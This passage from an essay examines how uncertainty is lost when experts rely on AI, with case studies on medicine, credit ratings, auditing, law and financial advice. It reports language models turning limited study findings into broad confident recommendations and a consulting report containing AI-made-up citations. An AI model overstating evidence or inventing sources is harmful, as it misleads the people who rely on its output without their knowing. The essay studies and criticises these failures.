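Researchers often express doubt about a medical claim by stating its conditions, such as which patients they studied, at what dose and for how long. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined whether AI summaries keep these conditions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a summary as overgeneralized if it turned a result about the people studied into a claim about people in general, changed a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

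One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A doctor who reads only the summary does not learn that the evidence covers six months, so she cannot tell her patient.

ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for several models as for specialists who summarize articles for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The specialists' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Models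 may overgeneralize because they are trained on people's ratings of answers, and raters may prefer confident answers that apply widely.

Some of the changes counted in the study are slight, and a doctor will rarely go wrong because "was associated with" has become "is associated with". The problem also varies by company. Summaries by Claude models, old and new, did not differ significantly from the originals. Among the other models, newer ones tended to overgeneralize more than older ones, but the study included no models released after March 2025, so it is a poor guide to the systems doctors use today. A doctor with ten minutes can at least repair this loss easily by opening the article and finding the conditions.

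### Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Finance relied on a chain of this kind on a very large scale in the years before 2008. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold slices of the income, called tranches. The bottom tranche took the first losses, and the top one lost money only when the losses had used up everything below it. Banks then pooled the less popular tranches from many such deals and sliced them again, creating securities called collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. Few investors could examine the loans, so they looked at the rating, a letter grade that agencies such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's worked out with statistical models.

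S&P estimated that a CDO with its top rating, AAA, had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that, by S&P's own figures, about 28% of these CDOs defaulted, more than 200 times the estimated rate.

The AAA tranches of the original loan pools did much better, losing only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, according to Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig's *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018). So the ratings failed worst after the second round of slicing, where one set of estimates had become the input to another.

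The models all assumed that defaults in different parts of the country would be only loosely connected, because house prices would not fall everywhere at once. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose that each of 100 loans has a 10% chance of default, and that a tranche backed by them loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of a loss is less than one in 1,000. Now suppose instead that the housing market has a 90% chance of staying healthy, in which case 6% of the loans default, and a 10% chance of collapsing, in which case 46% do. Each loan still has a 10% chance of default, but the tranche's chance of a loss is about one in ten.

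House prices did fall across the country, and investors could not have foreseen the effect from the ratings alone. A CDO and the debt of a solid company could both be rated AAA, although the CDO's rating depended far more heavily on one assumption. Investors also couldn't tell from the ratings that these securities would tend to fail together, so an investor who bought ten of them to spread her risk had spread it very little. A top rating from both S&P and Moody's was weak confirmation, because both agencies relied on similar assumptions about housing.

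This history is an imperfect guide to AI. The rating models were opaque to most investors, but people with the right training could follow them, and critics could name the assumption they objected to. Nobody can find the equivalent assumption by inspecting an opaque AI system. The incentives also differed. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and could run S&P's software themselves and adjust a deal until it just reached AAA, whereas a hospital that uses AI to score patients has no such control over what is being scored.

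Perhaps the most important difference is how much evidence was available. A hospital learns the outcomes of thousands of mammograms within a few years. The agencies had no recent nationwide fall in house prices to test their models on. An AI system that predicts defaults or market returns has the same weakness, because its record may be long and accurate but include no example of the event that would ruin the client.

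### Auditors and their tools

Investors also rely on auditors, who check companies' accounts. A rating comes in grades, but the usual audit opinion simply states that the accounts give a true and fair view. Auditors base that opinion on what they call reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that they don't put a number on.

The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the country's six largest audit firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI (*Thematic Review*, 2025). All six tested tools before using them, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. They therefore had no formal measurement to give an investor who asked whether the tools had made her company's audit more or less dependable. They mostly monitored how many teams used a tool, typically for licensing purposes. Only two firms recorded a tool's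 limitations in the documents that approved it, while others left this to training and guidance. The firms answered the FRC's questions in 2024, when they used generative AI mainly to help staff and not to gather audit evidence, so their practice may have changed.

In March 2026 the FRC issued guidance on generative AI and on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with some independence. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that auditors may misread how certain an output is or how much it covers. In one of its examples, a tool correctly finds and summarizes the leases in a set of contracts, but an auditor takes this for a summary of the whole contracts and never looks for other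 obligations that should appear in the accounts.

The guidance also describes how doubt can be lost inside a system before anyone reads the output. As an agentic system passes information from one component to the next, small errors can grow, and the meaning can shift even if every component works properly. The second round of mortgage slicing had a similar effect. As one remedy, the FRC suggests having several models attempt the same task, though their mistakes often overlap.

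Some of the doubt has never been quantified. Auditors traditionally examine a sample of transactions closely. An AI tool can examine all of them, but its finding about any one may be less conclusive. The FRC accepts that it may be impossible to compare the two kinds of evidence quantitatively, and leaves the matter to professional judgment. An auditor in that position has no probability to disclose to investors.

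Auditors who trust AI too little can also fail to pass on some of the doubt it raises. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's own estimate of a value in its accounts. Auditors who believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections than those who believed it came from a human specialist.

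### The report that Deloitte partly refunded

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms, to review the system that enforces the obligations of people on unemployment benefits. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to the news site CFO Dive. DEWR later released its correspondence with the firm.

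Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Paoli (2025) recounts in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that a researcher noticed some of the sources did not exist. On 22 August a journalist put these findings to the department. Two of the cited books were imaginary, although their supposed author confirmed that she had written blog posts with similar titles. A cited article was real but had the wrong title, and according to the journalist, Deloitte had used it to support a point that had little to do with the article's argument.

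Deloitte apologized at once and described the errors as poorly transcribed citations. It did not tell the employment department that AI had probably helped to cause them. Deloitte disclosed this on 2 September in a letter to a different department, Finance. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had also used it to summarize a court case and to complete and format citations.

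The cause of a citation error matters to a reader because someone who mistypes a title has probably read the book, while nobody can have read a book that software made up. As with Hancock's declaration, invented sources cast doubt on the rest. The client lacked this reason for doubt, and the firm did not supply it for at least ten days after the errors came to light.

The department asked Deloitte to return the final payment of A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reports that the firm refunded over A$97,000. Deloitte corrected the citations and the summary of the court case, and maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. That may be true, since much of the review concerned software and internal rules, not academic literature. But the department had hired Deloitte for an independent judgment on such matters, so it was poorly equipped to judge whether the findings still held. In Deloitte's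 *Apology* (2025), the head of the Australian firm admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the report needed further corrections in February 2026.

### Advisers who oversell their AI

Deloitte's client heard too little about AI, but some investors have heard exaggerated claims about it. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false or misleading statements about their use of AI. Delphia had claimed that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies were about to do well, a capability it did not have. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

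A client of such a firm may get ordinary advice in which every statement about her investments is reasonable. She is still likely to be too confident in it, because she thinks it comes from something more powerful than an adviser's judgment. Regulators can punish this kind of overstatement because it is a claim about the firm, which they can check against the firm's records. They would find it much harder to show that an adviser should have expressed more doubt in the advice itself.

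### What clients end up believing

Hardly any research has measured what clients end up believing. The studies of confidence mostly test people who read AI output themselves, and the financial cases show what experts reported but not how sure their clients became. A direct test would be to give advisers AI predictions of known accuracy, let them talk to clients, and then ask both groups how likely each prediction was to come true. Comparing their answers with the known accuracy would show at which step doubt was lost. Without such a test, we can only guess how much is lost overall.

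Experts may leave out doubt because they fear that clients will trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, including readers of the BBC News website. Telling people that a figure was uncertain reduced their trust in it and in its source only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The experiments used news items about topics such as unemployment and migration, and a patient waiting for a diagnosis may react differently.

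Words can also add doubt that the expert didn't intend. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, but David Budescu and colleagues have found that readers typically take it to mean a much lower probability. An adviser who is 95% sure that a bond will be repaid, and tells his client that repayment is "very likely", may talk her out of a good investment. If he has a sound figure, he would do better to give it to her.

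## What laypeople can find out about an expert's use of AI

When an adviser tells his client that a bond has a 95% chance of being repaid, he is open about his doubt, but she still has to decide whether to believe the figure. Reductionists think she first needs positive reasons to believe it, while anti-reductionists require only that she have no defeaters (reasons to doubt it). On either view, whether she should believe it depends largely on what she can find out about him and how much of the checking she may leave to other people.

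### Whether hearers have to monitor speakers

In *Against Gullibility*, Fricker (1994) calls the policy of trusting by default "an epistemic charter for the gullible". She thinks a hearer should always assess whether a speaker is trustworthy, because everyone knows that some speakers lie and many make honest mistakes. A trustworthy speaker is sincere and is competent on the point in question, meaning that if he sincerely asserted it, it would be true.

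The hearer only has to stay alert for signs of trouble, and much of this monitoring is unconscious. If she notices no such signs, she may presume that the speaker is sincere, and that he is competent on everyday matters such as what he had for breakfast. But on subjects where people are often wrong, she needs specific knowledge of his abilities and circumstances.

A patient who gets an all-clear letter after a cancer scan knows that her radiologist is trained. But Fricker counts relevant parts of a speaker's surroundings towards his competence, and the radiologist's now include an AI system. Fricker also thinks a hearer's main task is to work out why the speaker said what he did. The patient cannot do this, because the letter's wording is the same however the radiologist reached his conclusion.

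Monitoring speakers for signs of dishonesty may not help laypeople much. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from research on lie detection that people who monitor speakers do no better than people who trust them blindly. Monitoring is even less useful when experts rely on AI. A radiologist who passes on a wrong AI score usually believes what he writes, so his manner would not reveal the error even to a patient who met him.

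The alternative is to rely on a community that polices its experts. Goldberg (2017) develops this idea for instruments in *Epistemically engineered environments*. People who use a thermometer are entitled to expect its makers to have made it reliable, and anyone familiar with such practices can reasonably infer that the makers probably did. A patient could reason in the same way about hospitals and the software they use. However, *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* attributes to Goldberg and Lackey the view that hearers must do something to assess a speaker's reliability, which Goldberg thinks they may do subconsciously.

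Goldberg thinks a user who relies on an instrument's makers can lose the justification for her belief if they fail to do what she is entitled to expect, even though she has done nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, a patient whose hospital never tested its software may not be justified in believing her letter, and she has no way of noticing this.

### Goldman's five signs

In *Experts*, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. He counts the ability to use outside equipment and databases as part of expertise, so a radiologist who uses AI well is no less an expert for it. But AI affects how strong each kind of evidence is.

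A layperson can seldom judge an expert's premises, but she can watch how experts answer each other. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never rebuts any in return, the first probably knows more. Goldman considers quick, smooth replies a weaker sign, because a coached witness can produce them. AI has weakened both signs in written arguments, because a lawyer can now get a fluent rebuttal of every point in a few minutes without understanding any of them. The signs are more reliable in live cross-examination, where an expert has to answer without help.

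Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently, and experts who consult the same system have not. Patients now face this problem when they check a diagnosis with a chatbot. According to *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, patients often treat a match between the chatbot and their doctor as independent confirmation, and those who see a match tend to trust their doctors more. If the doctor consulted a similar model, the match is much weaker evidence than they think. When the chatbot and the doctor disagreed, most patients asked the doctor to clarify, interpreted the chatbot's answer in light of the doctor's explanation, or saw another doctor. These responses are sensible, since a disagreement at least shows that someone should check the diagnosis again.

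An expert's credentials don't certify the AI he uses, but a layperson can still check whether they fit the question. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, argues that jurors can often recognize an expert who is speaking outside his field, and that this is a reason to doubt what he says. His main example is the trial of Curtis Weeks, an HIV-positive prisoner in Texas who spat on a guard in 1988. The prosecution's experts on HIV included a psychologist and an orthopaedic surgeon, while the defence called an infectious-disease specialist who directed research on HIV. The jury believed the prosecution's experts over the better-qualified specialist and convicted Weeks of attempted murder, although saliva does not transmit HIV.

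AI makes it easier for experts to stray outside their field like this, since the surgeon could now produce a competent-looking review of HIV research in an afternoon. It could also make straying less harmful. Satta does not count simply accepting someone else's testimony as trespassing, and a surgeon who accurately repeated what a good AI system told him might have been right about saliva. But a juror would then be relying on the system, which has no credentials for her to examine.

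The fourth sign is whether an expert has a stake in the answer. *Experts* cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A client can ask her adviser whether he earns commission on a fund, but he may not know what the makers of his software earn from it. In 2020 Practice Fusion, a US company that supplied medical-records software, agreed to pay $145 million after admitting that it had taken kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for designing on-screen alerts to increase opioid prescriptions. The alerts were simple software, not AI, but the doctors who saw them had no conflict of interest themselves, so a patient who asked them about one would not have found out about the kickbacks.

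Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A layperson who couldn't predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. It is harder for a woman to judge a hospital's breast screening from her own results, because cancers diagnosed between screenings are rare. In the Swedish trial, they occurred in about 1.76 per 1,000 women screened without AI. A woman who has ten mammograms over twenty years at a hospital with that rate has about a 98% chance of never having such a cancer, compared with about 97% at a hospital with twice the rate. She could therefore learn almost nothing from her own results about which hospital she was using. A hospital that screens 10,000 women would expect about 18 such cancers at the lower rate and 35 at the higher one, so it could notice the difference.

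Even the hospital's record may be out of date. These cancers take up to two years to appear, so if the software's maker updates it every year, the latest complete figures will describe a version that the hospital no longer uses. The hospital can partly solve this by running each new version on stored scans whose outcomes it already knows. That would test the software, but not how radiologists behave when they use it.

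Goldman also suggests that a novice who has verified a few experts may infer that the people those experts trained are good too. This inference is weaker when the trainees rely on tools their teachers never used.

### Whether undisclosed AI use is a defeater

Goldman imagines someone sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed, listening to a man describe the make and colour of passing cars. The listener seems entitled to believe the man. Then the listener opens his eyes and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold, so he is clearly no longer entitled to believe him.

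A patient who learns only that her radiologist used AI does not know whether he also examined her scan himself. Suppose a blindfolded man describes passing cars, and a well-tested camera system tells him about each one through an earpiece. A listener who sees the blindfold can still believe him if he knows about the earpiece and has reason to think the system is good. If he sees only the blindfold, he should stop believing the man, even though the descriptions are accurate. Learning that a radiologist barely looked at a scan is like seeing the blindfold, while learning only that he used AI is like knowing about the earpiece without knowing whether the man is blindfolded.

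A defeater is information, so a patient who never learns about the AI has no defeater in the ordinary sense. But Goldberg says in a note that people who use an instrument are entitled to expect to hear about any innovation that matters to their use of it. If patients have a similar right, a hospital that says nothing lets them assume that radiologists read scans as they always have. On this view, the hospital's silence matters most if the new system made the letters less reliable. If it made them more reliable, a patient has lost a chance to object or to choose another hospital, but she seems no less entitled to believe her letter.

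The assumption also becomes less reasonable as AI spreads. A patient who knows that most US doctors use AI learns little when her own doctor reports using it. She would learn much more from finding out that nobody had tested the system, or that the doctor had lied about using it. In Fricker's terms, using AI bears on an expert's competence, while lying about it bears on her sincerity. A client who discovers the lie has reason to doubt other things the expert has told her.

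### What honesty costs an expert

Most US adults want doctors to tell them about AI, but they also think less of doctors who do. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a doctor on a five-point scale. Some saw a description that did not mention AI, and others saw one that mentioned a particular use of it. The average ratings were as follows:

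| AI use mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administrative | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnostic | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Therapeutic | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

The penalties were modest, at less than half a point, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the three uses of AI. People marked down a doctor who used AI for paperwork about as much as one who used it for diagnosis, although paperwork has little bearing on whether a diagnosis is right. They seem to have reacted more to the mention of AI than to how the doctor used it.

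Other experiments found the same pattern. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for invented family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did. Younger people reacted more strongly, which is surprising if the cause is unfamiliarity with technology. Part of the gap between the two groups of doctors may exist because people favor doctors who reject AI, not because they penalize those who use it. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, people trusted a doctor most when she explicitly renounced AI, which supports this reading. In that study, distrust of doctors who used AI was consistent across age, gender, education and political party.

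People may therefore prefer arrangements that are worse for them. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* asked 524 US adults which way of diagnosing a complex case they would trust most. Nearly 63% chose a doctor relying only on her own expertise, 27% chose a doctor who made a diagnosis and then consulted AI, and only 8% chose AI first with a doctor checking it. The Swedish screening trial used roughly this last arrangement, and radiologists with AI caught a larger share of cancers than those without it. Reading a mammogram is different from diagnosing a complex case, and people might reasonably want different arrangements for the two. But a woman who left a hospital like the Swedish ones for a radiologist who refused to use AI would probably be making a mistake.

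An expert whose AI improves her advice thus has a reason to keep quiet about it, and she can tell herself that her silence helps her clients. But she risks being found out. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who published 13 experiments on AI disclosure in 2025, found that people trusted professionals less when they admitted using AI, and least when someone else exposed it. If every expert had to disclose AI use, none could gain clients by staying silent. Clients might then trust the whole profession less, and some might avoid it. Sagona, Dai and colleagues point out in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI’s trust in humans* that trust affects whether people seek medical care at all.

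Experts could reduce the problem by disclosing more. A patient who is told only that her radiologist uses AI has nothing to judge by except her feelings about AI. She would have a reason to accept it if the radiologist could truthfully add that radiologists there find more cancers with the system than they did without it. In the survey of 524 adults, 94% said that a doctor's training on AI's limits and errors was at least very important to their trust, which suggests that many people care how an expert uses AI as well as whether she does.

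### What experts have to disclose

The law gives laypeople some information about AI, but rarely the kind they need to judge a claim.

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human in any message about a patient's clinical information that a medical practice produces with generative AI. The practice can leave both out if a licensed health professional has read and reviewed the message. The faulty draft about stomach viruses, discussed earlier, could therefore have gone to a parent in California without a disclaimer, because a doctor had reviewed it. A patient who sees no disclaimer can infer only that the practice didn't use generative AI or that a professional reviewed the message, and most of the doctors in that experiment reviewed the draft without fixing the problem.

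Texas goes further. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires health care providers to disclose AI use to a patient by the day they first provide the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Another Texas law, in force since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. In Texas, the woman with the all-clear letter would learn that AI was involved, perhaps from one of several forms, but she might not learn what the system had concluded about her scan or whether the radiologist had relied on it.

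The main guidance for US lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. It is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must tell clients about their use of generative AI if asked. They should also raise it themselves in some situations, such as when the AI's output will influence a significant decision in the case, and they may need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool. But the opinion does not create a general duty to mention that AI helped with routine research, so clients may learn much more by asking.

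US investment advisers have no comparable rule specifically about AI. They owe their clients duties of loyalty and care, must describe their methods of analysis in a brochure, and may not make false claims about their technology. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive software, but withdrew it in June 2025. An investor may therefore read an accurate brochure and still not know whether software wrote the recommendation she received.

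The EU's AI Act will require organizations that use certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone it to December 2027. It applies only to a specific list of uses, which does not include software that reads mammograms because the Act treats that software as a medical device. European data protection law also gives people rights over decisions made entirely by machine, but these would not normally apply when a radiologist reads the scan himself. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A patient might make the same argument about a radiologist who always follows the software's score, but she would first have to find out that he does.

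### Trusting institutions instead of persons

A patient who cannot assess her radiologist's software may still have reason to trust the organizations that approve and monitor it. In *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Klincewicz adapts conditions for warranted trust in scientists to doctors. The doctor must honestly tell the patient what he believes, and she must treat his word as a strong reason to believe it, though other information could override it. The claim must come from reliable medical research or practice that the doctor is in a position to trust. The patient must also have good reason to think that he is honest and that the claim has such a source. Few patients could meet this last condition by investigating each doctor themselves, so they rely on the profession, which spares them from working out the risks at every visit.

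Regulatory clearance is the most visible kind of institutional support. Sagona and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,016 AI devices by September 2024. But most reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Clearance is some evidence that a system works for its intended purpose, but it does not show how well it works in a particular hospital.

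The hospital's own tests are better evidence. Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals used AI or other predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. A patient who assumes that her hospital must have tested its software could easily be wrong, and on Goldberg's view that mistake could leave her without justification for what she believes.

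Outside audits can find problems that neither doctors nor patients would notice. Sagona and colleagues describe research by Ziad Obermeyer and others on a widely used tool that picked out patients who needed extra care. The tool gave Black patients the same risk scores as healthier white patients because it estimated need from past spending, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. No patient could have discovered this from her own score, and her doctor probably could not have either, since the bias shows up only when someone compares the scores and health of many patients.

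Klincewicz argues that institutional trust makes people less likely to blame an individual doctor for a mistake, but more likely to blame the institution. One bad system could therefore damage trust in many doctors who never used it. He also finds it hard to say whether a body set up to protect trust should be able to block a technology that would save lives. He considers it more promising to let patients contest any medical decision about them and demand an adequate explanation, though perhaps nobody can give one if the system is opaque.

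Only a third of Americans had confidence in the health care system in a 2023 Gallup poll cited by Sagona and colleagues. Hospitals could give people better grounds for trust by publishing how many women were found to have cancer between an all-clear and their next screening, for the periods before and after the hospital introduced AI. A patient could compare the two numbers without understanding mammograms or software.

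### Questions worth asking

Until hospitals and firms publish such figures, a layperson can ask her expert. The expert's answer supports a claim only if the expert is more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false, a test Goldman uses for second opinions. "We only use AI as an aid" fails this test because nearly every expert would say it whether or not the advice was right.

| Question | An answer that helps | An answer that adds little |
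|---|---|---|
| Did you form a view before you saw the AI's output? | "Yes, and I recorded it first." | "I always use my own judgment." |
| Has anyone tested this version on people like me? | The number of people tested and how often an all-clear was wrong | "It's extremely accurate." |
| Does this case really support my argument? (to a lawyer) | A copy of the decision, with the passage marked | "Our software checks every citation." |
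| What would make this forecast fail? (to an adviser) | "A national fall in house prices. There isn't one in the data." | "The model has an excellent record." |

Some of these answers are easier to check than others. A client can read the marked passage and may be able to tell whether it is at least about the right subject. But if a radiologist says he recorded his view first, his patient usually has only his word for it. Fricker would not let her assume he is trustworthy in order to show that he is. Records that someone else keeps, such as a log of when he entered his reading and when he opened the AI's score, would be better evidence.

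A layperson can also ask what information the system did not have. The answer is often useful to her, because she may have that information herself, as the sepsis patient who took beta-blockers did.
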